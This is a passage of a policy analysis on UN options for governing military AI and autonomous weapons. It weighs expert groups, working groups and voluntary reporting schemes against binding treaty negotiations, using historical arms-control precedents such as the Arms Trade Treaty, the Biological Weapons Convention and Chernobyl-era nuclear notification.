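The rule's drawback is easier to establish. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that during the last 15 hours of the autonomous weapons talks in September, American and Russian diplomats removed phrases requiring armies to operate such weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner. A group working on voluntary notices would have less text worth fighting over. Even so, one member could insist on deleting the deadline for a government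 to telephone its neighbour, and without that deadline the measure would lose most of its value.

The experts could soften this without giving up consensus by agreeing on a form with optional parts and letting each government announce which parts it will use. A state that disliked the deadline could then leave it out of its own practice and would have less reason to delete it for everyone.

### If the United States stays away

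American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, as Klare notes. If the United States stayed out of a group, no other member could explain how officers checked the system's suggestions.

The remaining members could still write definitions, a form and a procedure for calls, and test them on each other. They could also leave a place open. Mandates often allow "up to" 25 members, so the Secretary-General need not fill every seat. GCSP similarly argues that a working group process is universal if every state can join, even if some do not.

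Pakistan, which had been blocking treaty talks in the Conference on Disarmament, stayed out of the fissile material group. The group's members agreed on a report in 2015, but Pakistan continued to block the talks. An information exchange is less vulnerable to a state's absence. Japan and the Philippines, for example, can warn each other about stray drones without American permission, but no agreement between them would oblige American officers to answer their calls.

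Allies could fill a few of the gaps. A government that buys American drones could report how it tests them and what happened in any accident, as far as its contract allows. The United States may also be willing to help indirectly. According to Geiss, all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, fund UNIDIR's new AI centre. But funding a research institute commits a government to very little, and Geiss did not give the amounts.

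Russia's condition that all the big powers engage gives it an excuse to leave any group that the Americans boycott. But Russia attended the June exchanges without them, so it may find the excuse more useful for rejecting a text it already dislikes than for leaving.

### From resolution to report

The First Committee finished its 2026 session without creating an expert group, so the next normal opportunity is October 2027. Governments will know more by then. In 2026 they had to vote in October without knowing whether the CCW group would continue after its November conference, a difficulty GCSP had pointed out in advance. The group now has a mandate to 2028. Sponsors may still prefer to wait for the "structured dialogue" if the full Assembly approves it.

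Two earlier groups give an idea of the pace after that.

| Step | Arms brokering | Cybersecurity | An AI group at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assembly creates the group | 8 December 2005 | 22 December 2018 | December 2027 |
| The Secretary-General chooses the members | June 2006 | April 2019 | April to June 2028 |
| The experts first meet | 27 November 2006 | 9 December 2019 | November or December 2028 |
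| They adopt a report | June 2007 | 28 May 2021 | June 2029 to May 2030 |

In both cases, almost a year passed before the experts first met. The UN uses that year to collect applications, balance regional representation and find available meeting rooms. The pandemic disrupted the cyber group's later sessions, but its report was not due until 2021 anyway.

AI changed a great deal in the meantime. In February 2019, while the Secretary-General was still choosing the cyber experts, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, exactly a year before the experts adopted their report. Developers now release leading models several times a year, so many generations would be released and replaced while an AI group on this schedule did its work. Armies don't adopt each one immediately, which gives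 diplomats a little more time, but not years. The American airstrikes on Iran began and ended in the six and a half months between resolution 80/58 and the meeting it provided for.

The Assembly could shorten the wait by asking for applications within a month and a first session by June. Drafting is harder to speed up, because experts must consult their ministries on the texts. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said of the November talks that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats are very slow, according to an Associated Press report.

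A slow group can still produce something durable if it chooses its questions well. A form with questions about where a vehicle went, who could stop it and whether similar vehicles are still operating would have made sense in 2019 and probably will in 2030, but one with questions about a model's name and size will be out of date before the first session ends.

### Companies and researchers

The June exchanges set a precedent for giving outsiders broad access. The Assembly opened them to the full participation of "academia and civil society, including the scientific and technical community and industry", as quoted by UNODA. The Assembly could grant this access more easily because participants were not negotiating a text.

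The sponsor of an expert group would probably have to accept closed drafting sessions, because governments speak more freely about their own accidents when no competitor or journalist is listening. But the experts would then depend on the technical knowledge their ministries provided. To address this, the mandate could let each member bring an engineer as an adviser and set aside a day at every session for outside testimony.

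UNIDIR could organise much of this. In October 2026 it launched a forum on military AI and began consulting defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors on voluntary guidelines for the industry. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, so an expert group could give it a useful first task, such as finding out which facts a company can recover from a crashed drone.

Evidence from companies needs some care, because firms that sell to armed forces have secrets to protect and would like a form that makes their products look safe. A contractor may also need its government's permission to discuss a failure. The subject is already political, because at the June exchanges China accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Academic testers and retired officers might give the group franker answers.

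### Money and staff

An expert group is cheap by UN standards. The recent group on nuclear-weapon-free zones cost roughly $440,000. If an AI group cost about the same, the United States would owe about $97,000, since it pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget.

The UN is short of cash, largely because big contributors pay late or pay less than they owe. A new group therefore competes with existing bodies for interpreters and staff, and opponents can object to the expense without attacking the idea. In 2018 the Assembly asked UNODA to arrange the cyber group's regional consultations "through existing resources and voluntary contributions". This avoids a fight over the budget, but consultations then happen where a donor will pay for them.

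For small countries, the shortage of diplomats is a bigger problem than the shortage of money. In 2027 a government that wants to follow everything will have nine working weeks of meetings before the First Committee opens in October, with ten days each on autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and outer space, and fifteen in the Disarmament Commission. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi in April, when the Commission usually meets. GCSP warns of "process fatigue" and notes that states of all sizes already struggle to take part properly.

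With a closed group, 168 governments do not need to send anyone, and the group's budget normally covers the experts' travel. In an open-ended group, each government pays for its own delegation or does not attend. If mostly rich states attend, open membership adds less legitimacy than it seems to. Sponsored travel and online participation would help poorer states take part. Holding AI meetings in Geneva in the same fortnight as the CCW group would also help, though some small states have diplomats only in New York.

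### Three designs compared

Finally, a sponsor has to specify what happens after the report, which is where the main designs differ most. Most mandates leave this to a later resolution, which means another vote.

| | Closed group of 25 | Open-ended working group | Reporting scheme with an expert review every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 18 to 29 months to a report, on the two timetables above | Four years for the second cyber group, with a report each year | About two years from resolution to first reports, if it matches the arms register |
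| Expertise | High, if ministries send specialists | Uneven, and hard to use in a large room | Grows, because advisers and chairs return |
| Legitimacy | Weak among the 168 states outside | Strongest | Fair, since any state can report but few revise the form |
| Cost | About $440,000 in all | Perhaps $350,000 a year for ten days, judging by the CCW group | About $440,000 per review, plus a small staff |
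| Ease of blocking | Any of 25 members can stop the report | Any of 193 can | Any reviewer can stop a change, but reporting continues |
| Keeping up with AI | Poor, because the group dissolves | Good if it meets yearly and can agree | Moderate, with a gap of three years |

GCSP favours the working group. At the June exchanges, several states wanted such a group to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. The cyber working group is an encouraging precedent, since it led to a permanent forum that every government welcomed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

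The reporting scheme can continue without agreement on changes, which matters more under a consensus rule. If a member blocks a review of an existing scheme, governments keep reporting on the current form, whereas an expert group or working group may produce nothing if a member blocks it. The arms register has kept running this way through three decades of disputes over nuclear weapons and domestic production. For AI, one or two major powers will probably object to something at every meeting, so this protection may matter more than including every government.

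Someone has to design the form first, though, and a closed group with open consultations could do that fastest. A single resolution could mandate the form's design, set a start date for the exchange and schedule the first review. A sponsor who could not win support for a closed group could give the same mandate to a working group and let it appoint a small drafting team.

Three years between reviews is too long for this subject. The Assembly could let UNODA convene the national contacts online once a year to update the form's definitions and examples, while leaving the questions to the experts. The contacts could add a new type of vehicle in a few months, but changing what governments have to disclose about it would still require the slower expert group.

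## Regular exchange or binding negotiation

Under a voluntary reporting scheme, any government can stop reporting and build whatever it likes. Many states would therefore rather have their diplomats negotiate a treaty. A government can support both, but supporters of each disagree about which should come first and whether one hinders the other.

### The two positions

The United States wants any text on autonomous weapons to be non-binding. GCSP recalls that it has also called UN control over the future of AI a gross violation of national sovereignty. According to Klare, Russia's delegate firmly opposed binding measures of any kind at the June 2026 exchanges on military AI. Horowitz and Scharre, who drew up the incidents agreement, had a more constructive reason to consider voluntary measures, which is that rivals can start using them while they still disagree about limits.

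In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) gave the standard theoretical case for starting with soft law. They called a rule "hard" if it is legally binding, precise, and subject to interpretation by an outside body such as a court. A rule that is softer in any of these respects is quicker to agree on and restricts a government's freedom less. It also lets states learn about a problem before they commit themselves. Soft law can therefore be a step towards hard law, though Abbott and Snidal thought it was often worth having for its own sake.

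The other side includes Austria, the six states that joined it in proposing a protocol, the ICRC, and campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the November conference in Geneva to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". After the conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years", as Løvold reported.

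*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) offers a theory that supports this suspicion. It argues that when powerful states disagree about who gains from a rule, soft and hard law can work against each other. A government that dislikes a strict rule can promote a weaker text, then cite it as evidence that the strict rule is unnecessary. The American offer in September 2026 to exchange information about autonomous weapons fits this pattern, but a sincere offer would look the same.

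Governments are not consistent about legal form either. Pakistan has blocked talks on a fissile material treaty for years, yet it signed the 2025 statement calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. It seems to judge each treaty by its effect on Pakistan's security, as most states probably do.

### The arms trade: a treaty by majority vote

In 1997 a group of Nobel peace laureates called for a treaty on the trade in conventional arms. Governments already had several voluntary standards and soon added more. *Towards an Arms Trade Treaty* (Anders and Moreau, 2008) lists the UN arms register, guidelines that the five permanent members of the Security Council adopted in 1991, Disarmament Commission guidelines from 1996, and a 2001 programme against illicit small arms. None of these legally required states to refuse an export. Many states wanted binding export criteria in the 2001 programme,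 but the United States and others resisted.

In December 2006 the General Assembly asked governments whether a treaty was feasible and ordered an expert group to study the question. Only the United States voted against. About 100 governments replied. Many supporters cited the existing standards as evidence that common rules were possible. Egypt suggested that a politically binding text might be more appropriate than a treaty, and India thought a treaty premature.

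The experts, who included nationals of all five permanent members of the Security Council, met three times in 2008. They agreed on a report, but it did not decide whether a treaty was feasible and called only for further consideration "on a step-by-step basis". The Small Arms Survey (2009), a Geneva research centre, judged that the group had failed to reach even tentative conclusions.

Supporters then went back to the Assembly, which created an open-ended working group on 24 December 2008 by 133 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2009). The group was to look for points on which consensus could develop for "an eventual legally binding treaty", but the Assembly did not order negotiations.

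The United States changed sides in October 2009, under President Obama, on condition that the negotiating conference decide by consensus. The Assembly agreed and set the conference for July 2012. That conference ended without a treaty after the United States, followed by Russia and others, asked for more time. At a second conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. The sponsors had prepared for this by having the conference report straight back to the Assembly. On 2 April, five days after the block, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

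The arms register helped the treaty mainly by supplying definitions. The treaty covers the register's seven categories and small arms, and a party may not define the seven more narrowly than the register did when the treaty took effect. That spared negotiators a long argument. But governments had been reporting to the register for more than a decade before the Assembly took up the treaty, so the register does not explain the timing. The campaign, a persistent group of sponsors and the change of government in Washington explain it better. The 2008 expert group contributed little beyond giving its chair, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, experience before he chaired the working group and the 2012 conference.

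Because the treaty was adopted by vote, it went ahead without the support of China, India and Russia, which abstained. Of the three, only China has since joined. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and renounced its signature in 2019. In states that did join, the treaty has given courts law to apply. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court, relying partly on the treaty, ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighters to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court later ruled that the government itself had to reassess the export licence. A voluntary report on arms exports could not have given a judge the power to make either order.

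### Fissile material: two reports and no talks

In 1993 the Assembly called for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 and set up a committee in 1998, but the committee met for only a few weeks. Since 2009 Pakistan has been the main obstacle to negotiations. It argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks, so a treaty should cover those stocks too.

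In 2012 the Assembly tried to make progress despite the deadlock by creating a group of 25 experts, chaired by Elissa Golberg of Canada. They met for eight weeks in 2014 and 2015 and adopted a report by consensus. The report set out options on which materials a treaty might cover, whether to include existing stocks, and how inspectors could check production, but did not choose among them. A second group worked out possible elements of a treaty in 2017 and 2018 and also agreed on a report. The Conference has still not begun negotiations.

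Neither group ran an information exchange, and no member had to declare how much material it held. The case therefore shows only whether technical preparation leads to negotiation. It did not here, because Pakistan's objection was strategic and no inspection scheme would have removed it. The groups probably did not delay a treaty either, since the Conference had been deadlocked for years before the first group met. They may have made the deadlock easier to tolerate, but it is hard to name anything governments would otherwise have done to end it.

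Voluntary restraint achieved more than preparations for a treaty. Britain, France, Russia and the United States have each announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. But they could resume production without breaking a treaty, and India and Pakistan have not followed them.

### Biological weapons: reports in place of inspections

For biological weapons, by contrast, the ban came first. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to send one another yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they expanded the reports to cover vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

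For most of the exchange's history, fewer than half of the parties reported each year, though the share has risen to a little over half in recent years. The Soviet Union took part from the start while running a vast secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The voluntary exchange failed badly in this case, but the treaty failed just as badly, since the Soviet Union was also breaking a legal ban it had helped to write.

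In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of governmental experts to study how to verify compliance. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images to inspections on the ground. They found that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a protocol followed in 1995. By 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a text of about 200 pages that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations.

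The United States rejected the text in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch a country determined to cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. It also argued that visits would risk exposing secrets from drug companies and defensive research. The talks collapsed, and the parties have never agreed on an inspection system.

The weakness of the reports was one reason many governments wanted a protocol. The reports did not cause the collapse, nor did they delay the protocol, since the expert study began only five years after the exchange. Events after 2001 give critics of voluntary measures better evidence. The United States proposed national laws and other voluntary steps in place of the protocol, and the parties settled for yearly meetings to discuss them. The voluntary exchange became a substitute for inspections after the United States had decided against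 them for other reasons.

### Europe: limits after notifications

Europe is the usual example of confidence-building that led to disarmament. In 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks on cutting their forces in central Europe. The talks lasted more than fifteen years and produced no agreement, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had. Over the same years, diplomats agreed on the Helsinki notifications and then on the Stockholm rules.

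New talks on conventional forces opened in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 states signed a treaty in November 1990. Each bloc could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and inspectors could count these weapons. By the 1995 deadline, governments had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

The Stockholm rules clearly helped the talks by getting the Soviet Union to accept inspections on its territory that it could not refuse. Both alliances also helped by publishing detailed estimates of their forces shortly before the talks opened, which gave the negotiators figures to discuss. The negotiations would probably have taken longer without these steps.

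But Mikhail Gorbachev's policies explain more. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. The same policy change had made the Stockholm agreement possible in 1986. Because the notifications and the treaty shared a cause, the first seems to have led to the second more than it did.

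In this case, a binding treaty supplied definitions for a voluntary exchange. The treaty defined a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and carrying a gun of at least 75 mm. The UN arms register, which began a year later, uses the same two figures. The register later supplied terms for another treaty.

### Could governments write an AI rule that lasts?

A limit on AI has to pass tests that the limit on tanks passed easily. The table applies four of these tests to five possible rules, and the answers are rough judgements.

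| Possible rule | Can states define it? | Can outsiders check it? | How fast would it age? | What would a secret breach cost others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a neighbour when an armed uncrewed vehicle has strayed over the border | Yes | Often, by radar | Slowly | A dangerous misunderstanding |
| Keep autonomous ships a fixed distance from other vessels | Yes | Yes, if anyone is watching | Slowly, though longer-range weapons would weaken it | Little, since the breach would soon show |
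| Do not use autonomous weapons against people | Partly, now that the CCW group has a description | Rarely | Slowly | Lives, and perhaps a battle |
| Have a person check every target that software recommends | Poorly, since nobody agrees on what counts as checking | No | Slowly | A slower army could lose to one that cheats |
| Cap the computing power used to train targeting models | Yes, as a number | Partly, by tracking chips | Within a few years | Unclear, since more computing power does not guarantee a better weapon |

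A precise technical definition is easy to check but goes out of date. The treaty limiting European forces also became outdated, because it divided its limits between two alliances and one of them dissolved in 1991. Governments signed a revised treaty in 1999, but it never took effect because NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. By contrast, governments updated the politically binding successor to the Stockholm rules four times between 1992 and 2011.

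A rule about purpose lasts longer. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. But because the rule depends on purpose, an inspector cannot tell from a fermenter whether its owner is breaking it. A ban on software that attacks people without human judgement would likewise cover new technology but be hard to verify.

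Definitions are also political. Bruun and colleagues judged that the disputes over how to describe an autonomous weapon, though they look technical, come from states' interests in how many of their own systems a future agreement would cover. A voluntary reporting form can leave such disputes unsettled, because a government that reports too narrowly only makes its report less useful, whereas a narrow definition in a treaty can make a weapon legal.

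A limit on military AI would also be easier to break than a limit on tanks. A state that wanted to break the European limits needed months to build and move hundreds of tanks, and its neighbours would probably have noticed. An army that has promised to keep an officer in charge of each attack could remove the officer's role with a software update on the first day of a war. Its enemy would have to decide very quickly whether to do the same. Such a promise is a poor basis for planning a country's defence because it matters most in wartime and either side can drop it within minutes.

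### Why start a treaty now

Supporters of immediate talks can argue that limits are easiest to agree on before armies depend on a weapon, as with the ban on blinding lasers. Once a navy has bought a fleet of autonomous boats, retrained its crews and retired its older ships, it would have little to replace the boats if they were banned, and the manufacturer would lobby against the ban. On this view, opposition to a treaty would grow while states spent years exchanging policy papers.

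The supporters also have an outline for a text, a two-tier treaty that Bruun and colleagues describe as gaining support. One tier would ban weapons that no one can use lawfully, and the other would regulate the rest. The arms trade case suggests that supporters do not need every military power to agree in advance if they choose a forum that can ultimately decide by vote.

A treaty can also influence countries outside it. For about two decades after the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, there was almost no open trade in them, even though the largest military powers had not joined.

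The best reply is that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the same ban between December 2025 and February 2026, mainly because Russia, which was never bound by it, was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine. They had accepted the ban when the danger looked small. An AI weapons treaty without Russia and the United States would put Russia's neighbours in the same position from the first day, and they would have the most to lose of any members by obeying it.

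This objection is weaker against a ban on weapons that have little military value, or that are as dangerous to their owners as to the enemy, such as those whose behaviour nobody can predict. Armies lose little by giving up such weapons. But a treaty limited to them would not cover most military AI. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that states tend to obey treaties mainly because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

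### Why start with exchange

Urgency is another reason to start with exchange. Armed forces already use AI, and a stray autonomous vehicle could cause a crisis next month. A treaty signed in 2030 would come too late for that crisis, but a duty officer with a telephone number and an agreed list of questions could help the same night.

An exchange would also give negotiators facts they now lack. Nobody outside a few defence ministries knows how often military AI systems fail or how often officers overrule them. After a few years of incident reports, a conference could write rules about the failures that actually happen. Negotiators at the European talks in 1989 had similar help from figures that states shared voluntarily.

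However, the argument assumes that rivals will accept an exchange now. China and the United States declined to sign even the voluntary text at A Coruña. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, then asked whether such agreements change anything in practice when the strongest countries sideline them. The two governments' plans for a bilateral incident channel suggest that they will exchange some information when they see a direct benefit, but not that they will do so with everyone. Participation can also shrink, as it has in the arms register since its peak. If only countries with little military AI reported, the information would be of little use to negotiators.

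Treaty supporters also fear that an exchange would let governments appear to act while doing little. Pavlina Pavova, a UN cyber policy expert, said in CyberScoop's *UN seeks to build consensus on ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ AI* that the UN's new civilian AI bodies play "a confidence-building role at best", because they can advise but not enforce. A minister who wants to avoid a harder decision could easily present membership of such a body as a policy.

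The four older cases give this fear limited support, because no exchange clearly stopped a treaty that governments were otherwise ready to conclude. Pakistan stopped the fissile material talks and the United States stopped the biological protocol, each for its own reasons. The danger is greater when a single meeting has to divide its time between the two tasks. The CCW group has only ten days a year, so comparing national practice leaves its members less time to work on prohibitions. A separate body for the exchange would remove the competition for meeting time, but the two bodies would still compete for staff.

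### Two bodies at once

The talks that opened in Vienna in March 1989 show how separate bodies can work. The 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated limits on weapons, while all 35 states in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe negotiated better notifications and inspections. Both sets of talks produced agreements in November 1990. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland could help write the notification rules without having a say in the size of the alliances' armies.

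For AI, the CCW group could continue to work on autonomous weapons until 2028 while a General Assembly group designed the exchange. Supporters of a treaty would want assurance that the exchange would not replace one. To provide it, the Assembly could repeat the 1988 guidelines' sentence on substitutes and pre-conditions in the new group's mandate. A delegation could still cite the exchange as a reason to move slowly in Geneva, but others could cite the mandate in response.

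With two bodies, a hostile government could also obstruct one to win concessions in the other. It could, for example, refuse to discuss incident reports until the Geneva talks drop a paragraph it dislikes. In 1989 the leading powers limited such linkage because they wanted both sets of talks to succeed. Russia and the United States do not want a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the Assembly would do better to keep the two timetables independent and let the exchange start whatever happens in Geneva.

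### A date for deciding on negotiations

Governments could instead begin with an exchange and set a date for considering a treaty. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did something like this in 1991, when they agreed to hold a conference on the experts' verification report if a majority of them asked for one. No single government could therefore prevent the conference, although any of them could block its outcome. A majority did ask, and the conference met in September 1994 and authorised the protocol negotiations.

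The new CCW mandate sets a date but has no such trigger. The group needs consensus to recommend a legal form in 2028, so one party that opposes the recommendation could defer the question again.

The choice of trigger for treaty talks would affect whether governments take part in the exchange. If talks began automatically once 100 states had reported, a government opposed to a treaty would have a reason not to report and to discourage friendly governments from reporting. If talks began only when participation fell below 60 states, the same government would have a reason to report every year. The second rule is better for the exchange, but it would give supporters of a treaty a reason not to report. A fixed date avoids both problems, because no government can change it by reporting or not reporting.

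The Assembly can set such a date by majority vote. In 2009 it scheduled the arms trade conference almost three years ahead, which gave governments a deadline to work towards. A 2027 resolution on AI could set up an exchange and schedule a conference in 2032 to decide, based on the reports, whether to negotiate. Opponents could still cancel the conference, but they would have to win a later Assembly vote. The United States and Russia might refuse to join an exchange tied to a conference, so the sponsor would have to decide how much their participation matters.

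### A legal duty to report

The last mixed design makes reporting compulsory without limiting the weapons themselves. The countries of the Americas adopted a convention of this type in 1999. Its parties must report their arms imports and exports every year, and must announce major new weapons within 90 days of bringing them into service, even if their own factories made them. Reviews of the UN register have never led to regular reporting of that information. But only about half of the region's states have joined the convention, and the United States, by far the largest producer, signed without ratifying.

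A legal duty does not guarantee reports either. In 2025 the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty filed about 60 per cent of the annual reports due. That is a higher rate than the 39 per cent of UN members that reported to the voluntary register that year, but states that join a treaty are probably more willing to report anyway, so the law itself may account for little of the difference. Many of the missing reports are owed by governments that lack staff, a problem that a legal duty does not solve.

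The closest model for reporting AI incidents comes from nuclear power. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing, and the world learned of it only after detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It obliges a state to inform others at once if an accident might spread radiation across a border, and lists what to tell them, including the time, place and probable cause. The convention does not limit reactors or require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

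The same approach could suit AI. A convention could require states to report uncrewed vehicles that cross a border or use force without an order, and leave other military failures to voluntary notices. The duty to report would then cover the cases that neighbours are likely to detect, as it does in the nuclear convention. The drafters would have to set the threshold for reporting carefully. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied an accident and gave no notice. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so it is debatable whether the nuclear convention required Russia to report.

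Governments drafted the nuclear convention in four weeks. They could work so fast because Chernobyl had frightened them and because they could start from voluntary guidelines on the same subject, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in January 1985. Few governments had paid much attention to the guidelines before the disaster.
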